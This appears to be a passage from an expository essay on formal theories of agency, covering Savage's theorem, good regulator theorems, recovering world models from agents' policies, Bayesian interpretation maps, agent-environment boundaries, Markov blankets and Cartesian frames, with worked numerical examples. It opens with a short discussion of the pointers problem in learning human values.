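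He imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him snapshots of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. One world includes a genocide in an obscure country. He probably won't notice it unless the AI already considers it important enough to point out, so he will rank that world equal to an otherwise similar one without the genocide, even though he would prefer the second. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* concludes that an AI which relies only on such rankings will optimise people's estimates of their values, and will treat suffering as acceptable when nobody can see it. This AI has the same fault as the lawn robot, except that its sensor is a human judge.

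An AI that wants to serve a person's actual values has to find the hidden variables those values depend on in its own world-model, which may be more accurate than the person's and have a different structure. Some of these variables may correspond to nothing in the AI's model or in the physical world. For example, a person might want to keep the ghosts of their ancestors content, but a more accurate model would contain no ghosts.

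The same difficulty arises when a single agent revises its model. Hubinger and Xu imagine someone whose utility function takes three-dimensional states of the world and who then discovers that space has four dimensions. The function has no value for a four-dimensional state, just as "add 1" has no value for a word. They suggest a conditional utility function, which takes the agent's model of the world and returns the utility function to use with it. This agent can switch utility functions when its assumptions fail, but only if the conditional function already covers the new model.

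Jeffrey and Bolker's theory handles some revisions well. A parent who learns about neurons can keep the event "my child is happy" and add new events about the child's brain. But the theory gives desirabilities only to events with a probability above zero. If a descendant who wants their ancestors' ghosts to be content becomes certain that there are no ghosts, "the ghosts are content" disappears from the preference ranking. The descendant might then care about honouring the ancestors' memory, about the living relatives who still visit the graves, or about neither. Bayes' rule can lower the probability of ghosts, but it doesn't determine what the descendant should value instead.

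## Does coherent behaviour show what is inside the agent?

Savage's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. It doesn't show that the agent stores a probability or utility function, or that it multiplies probabilities by utilities. An observer who wants to know what the agent believes, or to correct the agent, needs to know how closely its internal workings match the theorem's description of its choices.

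### What behavioural equivalence leaves out

Behaviourally equivalent systems follow the same policy:

π₁(a | h) = π₂(a | h) for every history h and action a.

If the only offer is a $5 rain ticket, the index card taped to the barometer is equivalent to the computer that calculates posteriors. A longer list of offers can show a difference between them. If the ticket costs $7 and the barometer has fallen, the computer declines because the ticket is worth $6.32 to it, but the card still reads "buy". Equivalence therefore depends on which inputs and outputs are on the list. A printed table with a line for every combination of price and reading would match the computer on all of these offers.

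An engineer would still have to repair the table and the computer differently. Suppose the engineer learns that the climate is drier than expected and changes the computer's prior for rain from 0.3 to 0.1. Its posterior after a fall drops from 0.63 to 0.31, so it stops buying at $5. The table contains no prior, so the engineer would have to find and rewrite every line that depended on the old value.

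### Many beliefs that fit the same choices

An agent's choices can also leave its probabilities undetermined. Suppose Mara and Leo bet on tomorrow's weather, and a dollar's value to Leo depends on whether it rains, as it did for the agent that needed a taxi.

| | Mara | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability of dry weather | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Value of a dollar if it rains | 1 | 3/4 |
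| Value of a dollar if it is dry | 1 | 3/2 |

Consider any bet that pays x dollars if it rains and y dollars if it doesn't. Its expected utility for Mara is x/2 + y/2. For Leo it is

(2/3)(3/4)x + (1/3)(3/2)y = x/2 + y/2.

They value every such bet equally, so they always make the same choices. Leo thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but a dollar is worth half as much to him in the rain, and the two differences cancel. In general, choices determine only the product of probability and utility in each state. Multiplying a state's probability by a positive number and dividing the utilities in that state by the same number changes no choices, as long as the new probabilities sum to 1.

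Watching Mara and Leo learn doesn't reveal that their probabilities differ. After the barometer falls, Mara's probability for rain rises to 0.80 and Leo's to 0.89, but both will now pay up to $8 for a $10 rain ticket.

An observer can single out one pair of probabilities by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state, so that a dollar is worth as much in the rain as on a dry day. The only probabilities that then fit the choices are one half for rain and one half for dry weather. These probabilities are correct for Mara but not for Leo. Leo also satisfies Savage's postulates, since he prefers more money to less in either kind of weather, and no bet in dollars would reveal the mistake.

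The mistake is harmless to a bookmaker who only wants to predict Leo's bets, but not to someone who wants to know what Leo thinks about the weather. Levine describes the general problem that many pairs of world-model and goal fit the same behaviour, so an observer can't recover both from behaviour without further assumptions. An observer who already knows the goal can learn much more.

### What a good regulator has to store

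A regulator is a device that controls a system, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as (be isomorphic to) the system it regulates.

Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less. They measure success by how predictable the outcome is, so a heating controller that keeps a room at exactly 5 degrees gets a perfect score. Suppose the regulator sometimes produces outcome a and sometimes outcome b in the same state of the system. It could make the outcome more predictable overall by always producing whichever is more common. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state, and any randomness left in its output is unnecessary. Without that randomness, the output is a function of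 the system's state, and Conant and Ashby count such a function as a model.

A constant function also qualifies as a model, so a heater that is always on could be a "model" of the weather. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this definition is so permissive that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models. The proof also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the system's state, so it doesn't have to infer it.

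In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth changes the problem so that the regulator has to remember something. Information reaches it in two stages. It first receives an input X, which carries information about the system's state S, and stores some summary M. Later it receives a second input Y and chooses an output R, using only M and Y. The outcome Z depends on S, Y and R. The causal path from the first input to the outcome is

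X → M → R → Z.

The regulator maximises expected utility, and M must hold as little information as possible without lowering that expected utility. Y determines which decision problem, or "game", the regulator faces, and the regulator doesn't know Y when it stores M.

For example, let X be a month of barometer readings, S tomorrow's weather and Y the price of a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. Suppose one set of readings gives rain a posterior of 0.63 and another gives it 0.55. If the price is always $5, the regulator should buy in both cases, so M only has to record whether the posterior is above one half. If the price might be $6, the regulator should buy in the first case and decline in the second, so M must differ between them. If the price could be anything up to $10, any two posteriors call for different choices at some price, so M must be different for each posterior.

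If two different sets of readings both give a posterior of 0.63, then at any given price the best decision is the same for both, so storing anything that distinguishes them would waste memory. M therefore has exactly one value for each posterior. In Wentworth's terms, it is isomorphic to P(S | X), the posterior distribution over the system's state.

Unlike behavioural equivalence, this result concerns something physically stored between two moments, but it doesn't determine how the information is encoded. A regulator could store 0.63 as the letter q and look up "q, $6" in a table where the entry is "buy", without multiplying a probability by a utility. The proof also assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions and uses the smallest possible memory, so it doesn't cover a regulator that needlessly remembers Tuesday's reading.

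*Some Existing Selection Theorems* lists the result as the Gooder Regulator Theorem. A selection theorem is a result about what type of agent a process such as training, evolution or market competition will favour. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the older theorem differently, by letting chance affect the outcome even when the system's state and the regulator's output are fixed.

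### Recovering a world-model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an observer can learn from an agent that achieves many different goals. Their agent takes a history and a goal and returns an action. It can see the state of its environment, which has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The observer tries to recover the environment's fixed transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

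A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's preferences or rationality.

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose the observer tells a lawn robot to run a sprinkler ten times. The robot uses its first action to choose whether success means that at most k of the runs wet the lawn or that more than k do. If each run wets the lawn with probability 0.9, the chance of more than eight successes is 0.74, and the chance of more than nine is 0.35. A competent robot should choose "more than k" for every k up to 8 and "at most k" when k is 9. The observer can tell from this switch that the sprinkler works about nine times in ten, without ever seeing it run.

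The error in the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 201 steps, the error is at most about 0.03. With δ = 0.9, the robot only has to reach a tenth of the best possible success rate, and the error is still at most about 0.09. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so goals must be about four times as long to halve it.

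No similar result holds for an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such an agent puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. For example, if a cup of water never wets the lawn, a robot's choice of the sprinkler over the cup shows only that the sprinkler sometimes works.

They also tested agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses this unevenness by looking for guarantees about single transitions, which depend only on how well the agent handles the goals that test them.

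The recovered model describes the real environment, while a model fitted by Savage's method need not. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer might fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that picks every action at random and needn't have learned anything. Their own method excludes such an agent because random choices would fail the competence test.

It also avoids the ambiguity between Mara and Leo, because the observer gives the agent its goal. Levine describes an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that shows why this matters. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. The experimenter sets the variable so that the first treatment is the right one with probability α, and varies α to find where the agent switches. Suppose it switches at 1/3. If all cures count equally, the agent must take the first treatment to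 be twice as effective as the second when each is given to the right patients. But if a cure by the first treatment counts double, the same switch implies that the agent takes the two to be equally effective.

The paper's title uses "contain" in a limited sense. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy determines a world-model, but not that the agent uses one to plan, and Levine makes the same point about the earlier theorem. A table with an entry for every history and goal would pass the competence test, and the algorithm would extract an accurate model from it. Such a table would be far too large for most physical agents to store, so there is good reason to expect them to hold the information in a more compact form. But that argument relies on limited memory, as Wentworth's does, and is not part of the theorem.

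### Predictions as bets

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent at every goal in a set, follows a deterministic policy and fully observes its environment. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) drops all three assumptions. It requires only that the agent do well on average over a specified family of tasks, and it turns each prediction into a two-sided bet.

Suppose the lawn robot must report L if it expects the lawn to be wet this evening and R if it doesn't. If L wins with probability u, then R wins with probability 1 − u. The margin m is the distance between u and one half. Regret δ is the fraction of the best possible chance of winning that the robot gives up, and w is the probability that it picks the report less likely to win.

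The better side wins with probability 1/2 + m, and the worse side with probability 1/2 − m. Picking the worse side with probability w therefore costs 2mw. Dividing this by the best possible chance, 1/2 + m, gives Nayebi's lemma:

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

For any bet with a margin of at least γ, it follows that

w ≤ δ / c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

Suppose the regret is 0.05 and the margin is 0.25, so that the better side wins three times in four. Then c is 2/3, and the agent picks the worse side with probability at most 0.075. An agent at that limit wins with probability 0.925 × 0.75 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 0.7125, which is 95 per cent of the best possible 0.75. When the margin is only 0.05, an agent with the same regret can pick the worse side up to 27.5 per cent of the time, and when the margin is 0.01 the lemma sets no limit at all. Low regret shows that an agent makes the predictions that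 matter to its success, but not that it can tell a 51 per cent chance from a 49 per cent one.

Nayebi's main theorem for fully observed environments applies this lemma to the either-or goals. The observer adds up the agent's probability of choosing "more than k" over every k from 0 to n, subtracts one half and divides by n. The robot that chose "more than k" for the nine values from 0 to 8 gives an estimate of 8.5 / 10, or 0.85. With 100 runs of the sprinkler, an optimal robot would give 0.895. If the agent's average regret over all these goals is at most δ̄, the average error of the estimates is at most

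√[(1 + 2γ) / (1 − 2γ)] / √n + δ̄ / c(γ), plus a term of order 1/n.

The first term covers goals with k close to the switching point, which are nearly coin flips, so regret barely limits the agent's choices. The second covers mistakes on the remaining goals. With γ = 0.25, n = 10,000 and an average regret of 0.01, the two terms are about 0.017 and 0.015. Longer goals shrink only the first term. Richens and colleagues instead assume competence on every goal, so the error in their bound falls to zero as goals get longer, for any δ below 1.

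Even perfect transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened had the agent acted differently. In an example adapted from Nayebi, there are two possible worlds. In one, a hidden coin toss decides whether the lawn will be wet, whatever the robot does with a switch. In the other, flipping the switch reverses the result of the toss. In both worlds the lawn is wet half the time, whether or not the switch is flipped. If the robot leaves the switch alone and finds the lawn wet, flipping it would have made no difference in the first world but would have left the lawn dry in the second. An agent's success at these goals could not show which world it takes itself to be in.

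The rest of Nayebi's results cover agents that can't see the whole state. For these agents, he replaces transitions with tests. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations, and the agent bets on whether the actions will produce one of those observations. If the average regret is 0.05 and half the tests have a margin of at least 0.25, then on those tests the agent picks the worse side with probability at most 0.15 on average.

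An agent that meets this standard needs memory. Suppose the robot's sensor reads "dry" after two histories, but the robot saw storm clouds an hour ago in only one of them. The chance of a wet lawn by evening is 0.75 after the clouds and 0.25 otherwise. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way, and its regret averages 1/3 across the two whichever way it bets. Nayebi's theorem generalises this. If q is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of histories and a test produce this kind of confusion, average regret is at least q · c(γ) / 2. An agent with low enough regret must therefore remember the clouds, or something that correlates with them.

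Nayebi applies the same argument to lasting conditions such as a wet or dry season. He proves that memory must distinguish the seasons when the correct bets differ. He also compares the variables that track such conditions to simple functional components of emotion, but this is an analogy and not part of the proof. He further proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and their memories make no unnecessary distinctions, then their memories must be the same up to relabelling.

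These two-sided bets still don't reveal how confident an agent is. Nayebi constructs two environments, one where a hidden fact has probability p and one where it has probability q. Both probabilities are above one half, and every test has the same best bet in both environments. The agent would make the same choices whether the probability were 0.6 or 0.9.

To separate such cases, the observer can offer the agent a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance λ of winning, and vary λ. Suppose the agent's probability is 0.63 and the observer uses ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal agent prefers betting on the test to entering any of the six lotteries with chances up to 0.55, so the observer estimates its probability as 6/10. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the estimate's average squared error is at most 2δ̄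 + 1/(4K²). This extends de Finetti's method of offering tickets at different prices to agents that make mistakes.

The proof for partially observed environments also keeps de Finetti's restriction on the bets. The agent's report of L or R is a separate output that the environment ignores, and the observer specifies the actions that follow. The report can affect the agent only by winning or losing, so it is a bet specified in advance. Nayebi argues that this loses no generality, because before acting, any agent can commit internally to one of two plans without changing its environment. That is plausible for a robot betting on rain, but it fails for a forecaster whose announcement can cause a run on a bank, or for an agent whose memory a competitor can read, because making the report could change the probability that the test was supposed to measure.

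Nayebi also acknowledges that no argument of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish between internal states when none of its goals depend on the difference.

### Reading beliefs from physical states

An observer who can look inside a machine can also ask whether its physical states change as beliefs should. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) makes this question precise. It describes a machine by its possible states, its possible inputs and a rule for how each input changes the state. An interpretation adds a hidden variable H, a model φ(s | h) that gives the probability of input s for each value h of H, and an interpretation map ψ from each machine state to a probability distribution over H. This distribution is the belief that the observer attributes to the machine in that state.

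The map must be consistent with Bayes' rule. If input s takes a machine with no randomness from state y to state y′, then

ψ(h | y′) = φ(s | h) · ψ(h | y) / Σ φ(s | k) · ψ(k | y), summed over all values k of H,

whenever the machine's attributed belief gave that input a positive probability.

One of their examples is a counter, which we can imagine going up by one after a wet day and down by one after a dry day. The hidden variable is the local climate, which is either wet, with rain on 75 per cent of days, or dry, with rain on 25 per cent. If a reading of zero means that both climates are equally likely, a reading of k must mean that the wet climate has probability 3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ). This probability starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.75 after one wet day and 0.90 after a second. Bayes' rule gives the same second update, from 0.75 to 0.5625 / 0.625 = 0.90. A dry day then returns the counter to one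 and the posterior to 0.75.

The same counter fits other interpretations. If rain falls on 80 per cent of days in the wet climate and 20 per cent in the dry one, the readings stand for different probabilities, and every update is still correct.

| Counter reading | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of wet climate, with rain on 75% or 25% of days | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
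| Probability of wet climate, with rain on 80% or 20% of days | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The consistency condition does exclude some interpretations. A counter that goes up after a wet day but stays the same after a dry one can't have the beliefs in either row, because a dry day should lower the probability of a wet climate. Some machines have no interesting interpretation. Suppose a machine with finitely many states can move from any state to any other after any input. Bayes' rule requires a single posterior after each input allowed by the belief attributed to the machine. But any state might come next, so all the states must stand for that same posterior, and the machine's beliefs can never change.

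If heat could flip any bit in a physical machine's finite memory at any moment, every transition would be possible, and only an unchanging belief would fit the machine exactly. How rarely the flips happen doesn't matter, because the condition depends only on which transitions are possible. Virgo and colleagues expect that approximate Bayesian updating has similar conditions, which physical machines would be more likely to meet.

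The condition also lets a machine move to any state after an input to which its attributed belief gives probability zero, because Bayes' rule defines no posterior in that case. And it requires only that the beliefs be consistent with each other. The counter's updates would still be correct if someone moved it indoors and connected it to a coin-tossing machine, although its attributed beliefs would then be about a climate that has nothing to do with its inputs.

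*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the approach to goals and actions, using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) with rewards added. The interpretation includes a reward for the results of the machine's actions and a model of how those actions affect the hidden state. A machine counts as an agent under this interpretation if its beliefs update by Bayes' rule and its output is always optimal given those beliefs and rewards.

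Suppose the counter controls a device that, whenever the reading is above zero, buys a $5 ticket that pays $10 if the climate is wet. With rewards in dollars, this policy is optimal under both rows of the table. If the reward were the same whatever happened, any output would be optimal, so the choice of reward raises the same triviality problem as an unrestricted utility function. Biehl and Virgo note that even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing a hidden state, since the hidden state need not exist outside the interpretation.

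Interpretation maps also give the good regulator theorem a more defensible form. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) count a machine as a good regulator if some set of joint states of the machine and its environment lies within a target range, and the pair never leaves that set once inside. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a machine as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities.

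Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, and the room is always below 23 when the heater is on and above 21 when it is off. An observer can read "heater on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 23 degrees, and "heater off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 25. A heater with only one state might also keep a well-insulated room in range. Its single belief would be that the room is between 19 and 25 degrees, which is a model only in a trivial sense. This is how Virgo, Biehl and their co-authors account for the many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model of the world. The observer chooses the target range and the interpretation, but the machine's dynamics determine which interpretations are possible.

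An interpretation map therefore connects probabilities to physical states more closely than behavioural equivalence does. But someone must first choose which part of the world counts as the machine, and what its states, inputs and outputs are. The index card never changes state, so alone it has at most one fixed belief. If the machine is the card and the barometer together, a fallen needle can stand for a 0.63 probability of rain and an unmoved needle for 0.10. Under that interpretation, the same purchases come from a system that updates by Bayes' rule.

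## Where does the agent end and the environment begin?

We can draw the agent's boundary around the index card alone, or around the card together with its barometer. The Bayesian signature requires us to choose a boundary before we can list the agent's observations and actions.

### An interface that works both ways

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an interface as a pair of finite sets, the actions A and the observations O, each with at least two members. An agent and an environment are then two functions:

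agent: histories ending in an observation → probabilities over A

environment: histories ending in an action → probabilities over O

If we swap the set of observations with the set of actions, every agent becomes an environment and vice versa. For example, a thermostat observes "cold" or "warm" and outputs "heat on" or "heat off". After the swap, the room is an agent that observes whether the heat is on and acts by becoming cold or warm, and the thermostat is its environment.

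The symmetry between agent and environment also applies to influence. An agent's empowerment is how much its actions can influence its later observations, and its plasticity is how much its observations can influence its later actions. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity.

They also show that the two can be in tension. Suppose a robot and its environment exchange binary signals for 100 rounds, with the robot going first. If the environment tosses a fair coin each round and the robot repeats the latest result, 99 bits of information flow into the robot and none flow out. If the robot tosses the coin and the environment echoes it, 100 bits flow out and none flow in. The two flows always add up to the total information that the two signal sequences carry about each other, which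 here can't exceed 100 bits, so a robot that fully determines its observations learns nothing from them.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. This criterion excludes a machine that ignores its inputs, but it doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the room, because if both quantities are above zero for one, they are above zero for the other.

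### One system divided in two ways

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency cannot be measured without first making certain choices, which they call a reference frame. On the account they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. An observer has to make a choice about each of these. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have that as its goal, unless the observer has a rule that excludes trivial goals. For the boundary, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or the surroundings depending on the activity.

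Where we draw the boundary can change the numbers an engineer relies on. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers programs that learn to play video games. These programs commonly shrink each screen image before a neural network evaluates it. We can count the shrinking as the agent's first step or the environment's last, and the program runs the same either way.

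Suppose two full-size images appear equally often, and the only available action earns 1 point after the first and nothing after the second. Shrinking makes the images identical, so the program predicts 0.5 points for both. A standard guarantee for such a program is that its average reward will be at least the best achievable average minus twice the root-mean-square error of its predictions.

| | Agent shrinks the image | Environment shrinks the image |
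|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Two different images | One image |
| Correct prediction | 1 for the first, 0 for the second | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error of predicting 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed average reward | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

The program earns 0.5 on average, since it has only one action. The gap between the guarantees comes entirely from where we drew the boundary between agent and environment. Jiang removes the gap with an analysis that uses the images only through the values the program's candidate functions give them on ordinary data. This yields 0.5 for both boundaries.

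Jiang's repair shows that a careful theorist can sometimes avoid depending on the choice of boundary, but the best achievable reward still depends on that choice. If the game had a second action that was rewarded only after the second image, an agent that received full-size images could do better than one that received shrunken ones.

### Do some boundaries predict better than others?

Many boundaries are possible, but some are better than others. Someone could group a robot's left wheel with a nearby shrub and call the pair an agent, but the grouping wouldn't help predict anything. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method for finding individuals without assuming in advance what they are. The method takes measurements of many variables over time and sorts the variables into groups, counting a group as legitimate if it carries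 information from its past into its future. On this account, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals, as an ant colony contains ants.

For example, suppose a thermostat is on for half the hours in a year and stays in the same state from one hour to the next 90 per cent of the time. Its present state carries about 0.53 bits of information about its next one, while the present state of a coin tossed every hour carries none.

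*Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) criticises this measure for depending on the distribution of states in the data. If we had recorded the thermostat only during a summer when the heating never came on, its state would have been constant and its score zero, even though its mechanism was the same as in winter.

Abel and colleagues also suggest that we might choose a frame by its predictive power. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held roughly that we should treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so is useful. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give a formal version. They describe an object moving around a grid either as a device, by its mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable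 each description is, given the object's behaviour. This can help an observer decide whether something is an agent, but the observer must first choose that thing's inputs and outputs.

The boundary might also follow from physics alone. A boundary is a Markov blanket if, once we know its states, the inside gives us no further information about the outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston holds that Markov blankets arise wherever things influence each other only at short range, and that under further conditions we can interpret the inside as performing approximate Bayesian inference about the outside.

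Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested the screening claim on simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson used the net flow of two chemicals across each spot's edge as the blanket. Taking the flow into account raised the dependence between inside and outside from 0.075 to 0.130 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Pearson explains that the flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. If we know that the difference is 2, learning that the inside is at 5 tells us the outside is at 3. Using the concentrations at the edge as the blanket instead lowered the dependence by only 19 per cent.

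A thicker boundary, a band of the surrounding chemicals 24 pixels wide (slightly more than a spot's radius), screened off almost everything beyond it. But around disks of the same size placed where there was no spot, a band of only 16 pixels was enough. Diffusing chemicals produce this kind of screening everywhere, so it can't distinguish a spot from empty space. Pearson's test used averages for the inside and outside at single moments, so it doesn't rule out a subtler blanket that takes account of a spot's history. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes many nested and partly overlapping blankets for the processes that maintain an organism, rather than one boundary around it.

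The objection to frame-dependence is correct that some boundaries are better than others, but which ones are better depends on the data and on what the observer wants to predict. For example, it makes sense to treat the card and barometer as one machine when predicting purchases of rain tickets, but someone who has to repair the barometer should treat them as separate.

### Worlds in a table

Cartesian frames make the boundary an explicit part of the mathematics, so that we can compare different choices. Scott Garrabrant developed the theory, and Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, present part of it for philosophers. A frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function

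A × E → W,

which gives the world that results from each pair of options. Unlike Hubinger and Xu's Cartesian world models, a frame has no built-in observations, internal states or time steps.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* illustrates the idea with a matrix for an umbrella example. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the environment's options, and each entry is the resulting world.

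| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| Leave umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

The agent can ensure that the world belongs to a set if at least one row lies entirely inside that set. It can prevent this if at least one row lies entirely outside the set, and it controls the set if it can do both. The walker in this table controls whether they have an umbrella but not whether it rains. They can ensure that they stay dry by taking the umbrella, but they can't prevent it, because even without the umbrella they stay dry if the sun shines.

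The theory also uses the table to define what an agent can observe. An agent can observe whether the world is in a set S if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches the first in worlds inside S and the second in worlds outside S. The walker can't observe whether it is raining, because the table has no row for taking the umbrella in rain and leaving it in sun. If the walker can look out of the window before deciding, the table gains two rows, "take it only if it rains" and "take it only if it is sunny", and the walker can then observe whether it is raining.

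An agent can't observe anything that it controls. To observe whether they have an umbrella, the walker would need an option that amounts to "leave the umbrella if I have it and take it if I don't", and no world fits that description. "Observe" here covers only the facts on which an agent can base its choice. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which a walker can observe an umbrella by feeling it in their hand.

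The same four worlds admit several frames:

| Who counts as the agent | Rows × columns | What it controls | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The walker, without looking outside | 2 × 2 | Whether the walker has an umbrella | Nothing |
| The walker, after looking outside | 4 × 2 | Whether the walker has an umbrella, and whether having one matches the weather | Whether it rains |
| The weather | 2 × 2 | Whether it rains | Nothing |
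| A powerless bystander | 1 × 4 | Nothing | Everything |
| The walker and the weather together | 4 × 1 | Everything | Nothing |

Swapping the rows and columns of the walker's original table gives the frame in which the weather is the agent, as a similar swap did for the room. The bystander observes everything only in a technical sense, because it has just one option and so already follows every conditional plan.

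A frame can also include worlds in which the agent never exists. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds a third column to the umbrella table for the case where a meteor hits the earth before the walker is born. Both rows now contain the meteor world, so the walker no longer controls anything, including whether they have an umbrella. They can still ensure that, if there is no meteor, they have an umbrella. The "assume" operation removes the meteor column and restores the walker's control.

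Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to move between levels of description. If we merge the three dry worlds into one, the top row becomes "dry, dry" and the bottom row "wet, dry". An agent smaller than its world needs coarse descriptions like this. We can also use the theory to describe a company as one agent and its sales department as another agent within it.

Frames contain no probabilities or utilities, so they show what an agent could do but not what it will do. They also assume that the agent is free to choose any row. The theory doesn't determine which frame to use for a particular lump of matter.

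### An interface derived from physics

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, begin with the lump of matter and derive an interface from the laws that govern it. They assume the environment is universal, meaning it can simulate any computation, and uniformly local, meaning every small part changes by the same rule and depends only on nearby parts.

Their example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each black or white. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, so influence can travel only one cell per step. To predict a block of 100 × 100 cells one step ahead, we need the colours of the block and of the 404 cells in the ring around it. To predict it ten steps ahead, we need the block and a border ten cells wide, which contains 120² − 100², or 4,400, cells.

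An embedded automaton in such an environment consists of input cells X, internal cells Θ and output cells Y, with two rules:

update: X × Θ → Θ

output: X × Θ → Y

The main condition is that, for some number of steps k,

bᵏ(Θ) = X,

where bᵏ(Θ) is the border that we need in order to predict the internal cells k steps ahead. In other words, everything outside that influences the internal state during those steps has to pass through the input cells.

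Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, if the condition holds, the automaton acts as a policy with memory in a partially observable Markov decision process. The hidden state is the whole grid, the observation is the colours of the input cells, and the action is the colours of the output cells. The input and internal cells determine the internal cells k steps later, so the same observation and memory always produce the same new memory. The output rule supplies the action. Decision theorists usually assume this loop of states, observations and actions, but here it follows from how the grid works.

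The condition is also very easy to meet. Every region of the grid has a border, so we can always satisfy it by calling the whole border the input. An empty patch of the grid then has as good an interface as a pattern that plays chess, just as a band of chemicals screened Pearson's empty disks. So we can use this result to identify an agent's interface only after we have picked out the agent some other way.

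Another of their proposals might help with that. They define an automaton's interactivity as the length of the shortest program that outputs its future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past behaviour. They intend this to measure how well an automaton can keep adapting. But an empty patch would also score low, because its future is simple, and so would random noise, because its past doesn't help to predict its future.

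Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that every embedded automaton has limited capacity. With m internal cells of two colours each, it has at most 2ᵐ internal states, so an automaton with three internal cells has at most eight. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within eight steps and then repeat itself, so it could never water a lawn on every ninth step without an outside signal. Adding cells only raises the limit, while the grid as a whole can run computations that need unlimited memory.

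This affects the Bayesian signature. The counter that went up on wet days and down on dry ones followed Bayes' rule exactly because it had a separate reading for every possible posterior. With ten internal cells, it has at most 1,024 readings. Once it reaches the highest, another wet day should raise the probability of a wet climate again, but the counter has no reading for the new value. So no automaton of this kind can follow Bayes' rule exactly in that problem forever.

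An embedded automaton also has a minimum size, and the grid may need several steps to carry out one step of the automaton. Both limit how finely the automaton can observe its surroundings.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

Suppose the lawn robot's only official input is its moisture sensor, and a technician opens the casing and changes its memory. The technician has influenced the internal state without going through the input, so the condition fails. The robot has no update function, because the same memory and sensor reading can lead to different new memories. It also has no policy in the usual sense, because its behaviour no longer depends only on its history of observations and actions. If its memory held a probability of rain, the new value need not be an update of the old one on any evidence.

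We could restore the condition by counting the technician's cable as another input. But then a signal that replaces the robot's whole program is an observation, and a robot reprogrammed to poison the lawn is formally the same agent, following the same policy after an unusual observation. Similarly, if the input to an automaton in the Game of Life is its whole border, the arrival of a glider (a small pattern that travels across the grid) is an observation even if the glider wrecks the automaton. The mathematics still works, but an observation need no longer be evidence that the agent can use.

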